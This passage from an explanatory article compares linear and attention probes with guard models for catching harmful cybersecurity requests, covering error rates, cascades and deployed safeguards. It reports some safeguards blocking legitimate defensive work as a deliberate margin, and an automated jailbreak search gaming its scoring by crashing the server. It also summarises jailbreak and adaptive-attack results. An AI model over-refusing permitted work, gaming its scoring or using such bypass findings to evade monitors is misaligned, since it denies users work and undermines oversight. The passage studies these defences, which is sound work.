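| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
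| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

The rolling-window probe performs nearly as well as the attention probe that underwent resource-intensive training on long prompts. The moving average that worked well in Anthropic's 2025 experiments did badly here, flagging 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A way of combining scores that works well for biology prompts may therefore work poorly on a million tokens of code.

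In Kramár and colleagues' main results, both Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper states that one probe outperformed all the language models. The differences are small and the error bars wide, so a fairer conclusion is that the best probes came close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These probes did better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which missed 55% of the long attacks.

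Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best, to design probes. It tried about 2,500 designs, some of which resembled MultiMax. The best of these had a weighted error of 2.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rolling-window probe's. When the researchers used the same system to invent jailbreaks, it sometimes wrote prompts long enough to crash the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. They changed the scoring to stop this.

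### Consulting a larger model on 8% of prompts

The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts, which is too many for it to be used alone. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and, at that rate, raise about 7,000 false alarms.

In Google's cascade, the probe decides the easy cases itself, and Gemini decides only when the score falls between two thresholds:

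$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask Gemini} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Anthropic's system, by contrast, can allow an exchange based on the probe alone but doesn't block one without the guard model's score. This makes harmless requests less likely to be blocked, but it means running the guard model even on blatant attacks. Since attacks are rare, the extra computation should be small.

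Using the rolling-window probe first and sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A cheaper setting, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost, still had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash than in the best setting increased the error, as we would expect if the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the more expensive Pro. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the large cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

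Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their rolling-window probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which versions the probe flagged should do at least as well.

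The probes monitor only what the user sends, so they can't use evidence from the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues also didn't test probes that use every layer, the option that worked best for Anthropic. Their results have nevertheless informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini products.

### Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic still used this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, a probe screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests. A guard model then examines the suspicious cases, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the conversation.

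Most of Anthropic's products no longer refuse flagged requests and instead pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. False alarms therefore disrupt users less, and Anthropic accepted more of them. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. We can't compare this directly with the earlier 0.05%, which counts individual requests and covers a narrower range of topics, but the safeguards clearly intervene much more often. Anthropic calls this extra caution a deliberate "safety margin" and accepts that it blocks some requests the company would prefer to allow.

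The test results in the Anthropic card apply to the whole system, not to the probe alone:

- On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software bugs into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then.
- An automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. It completed 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.
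- In a public competition on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. The participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a blocked conversation.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though it couldn't reliably complete a long one.

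The UK result is the most informative about determined attackers, because the institute combined manual and automated methods and tested the version that Anthropic released. It suggests that the safeguards are much better at preventing long, complex attacks than at stopping every harmful answer. That may prevent some of the worst misuse, but a single answer about how to exploit a flaw can be valuable to a skilled attacker.

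Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages with one difference in wording. The Fable 5 probe escalates traffic it flags as "suspicious", while the newer probe escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. If the wording reflects a real change, the probe now has the simpler task of recognising a topic, and the guard model decides whether the request is harmful. Reframing a request should be less likely to fool such a probe, but more harmless traffic will reach the guard model.

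Anthropic also uses linear probes to find examples for testing its safeguards. It sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged as searches for software vulnerabilities, had a language model grade the samples, and measured how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. In this test, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches for vulnerabilities than Fable 5, and about as many as Claude Opus 5. In a separate test on a general mixture of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

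OpenAI has used a similar approach. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the safeguards for its ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 first used a fast classifier to find conversations about high-risk topics such as biology, then examined those conversations with a model that required more compute. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations.

### Probes compared with guard models

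Academic comparisons often favour probes because the researchers train the probe on the task but use the guard model without further training. The Anthropic experiments are fairer, since the probe and the guard models were trained on largely the same examples. In those experiments, the probe nearly matched a guard model built from Haiku 4.5 on recorded jailbreaks but raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. Google gave its guard models a written instruction but no special training, and Flash still made half as many errors as the best probes on some kinds of attack. In conversations that became harmful over several turns, for example, Flash missed 14% of attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 26%.

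Probes can check replies faster than a separate guard model can. A probe can score each token as the language model produces it, while a guard model has to process the new text first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that this delays the check by at least one run of the guard model. The delay matters most for streamed replies, which the user reads as they appear.

Guard models are easier than probes to reuse across models and to update. If a guard model works from written instructions, the operator can change its policy by editing them, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples and a new threshold. The same guard model can also protect several models, including those whose internals the operator can't access, so a business that builds on someone else's model has little choice but to use one. A developer with access to its own model's internals can use both. Probes need so little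 compute that checking every token is practical, even if the guard model handles most of the difficult cases.
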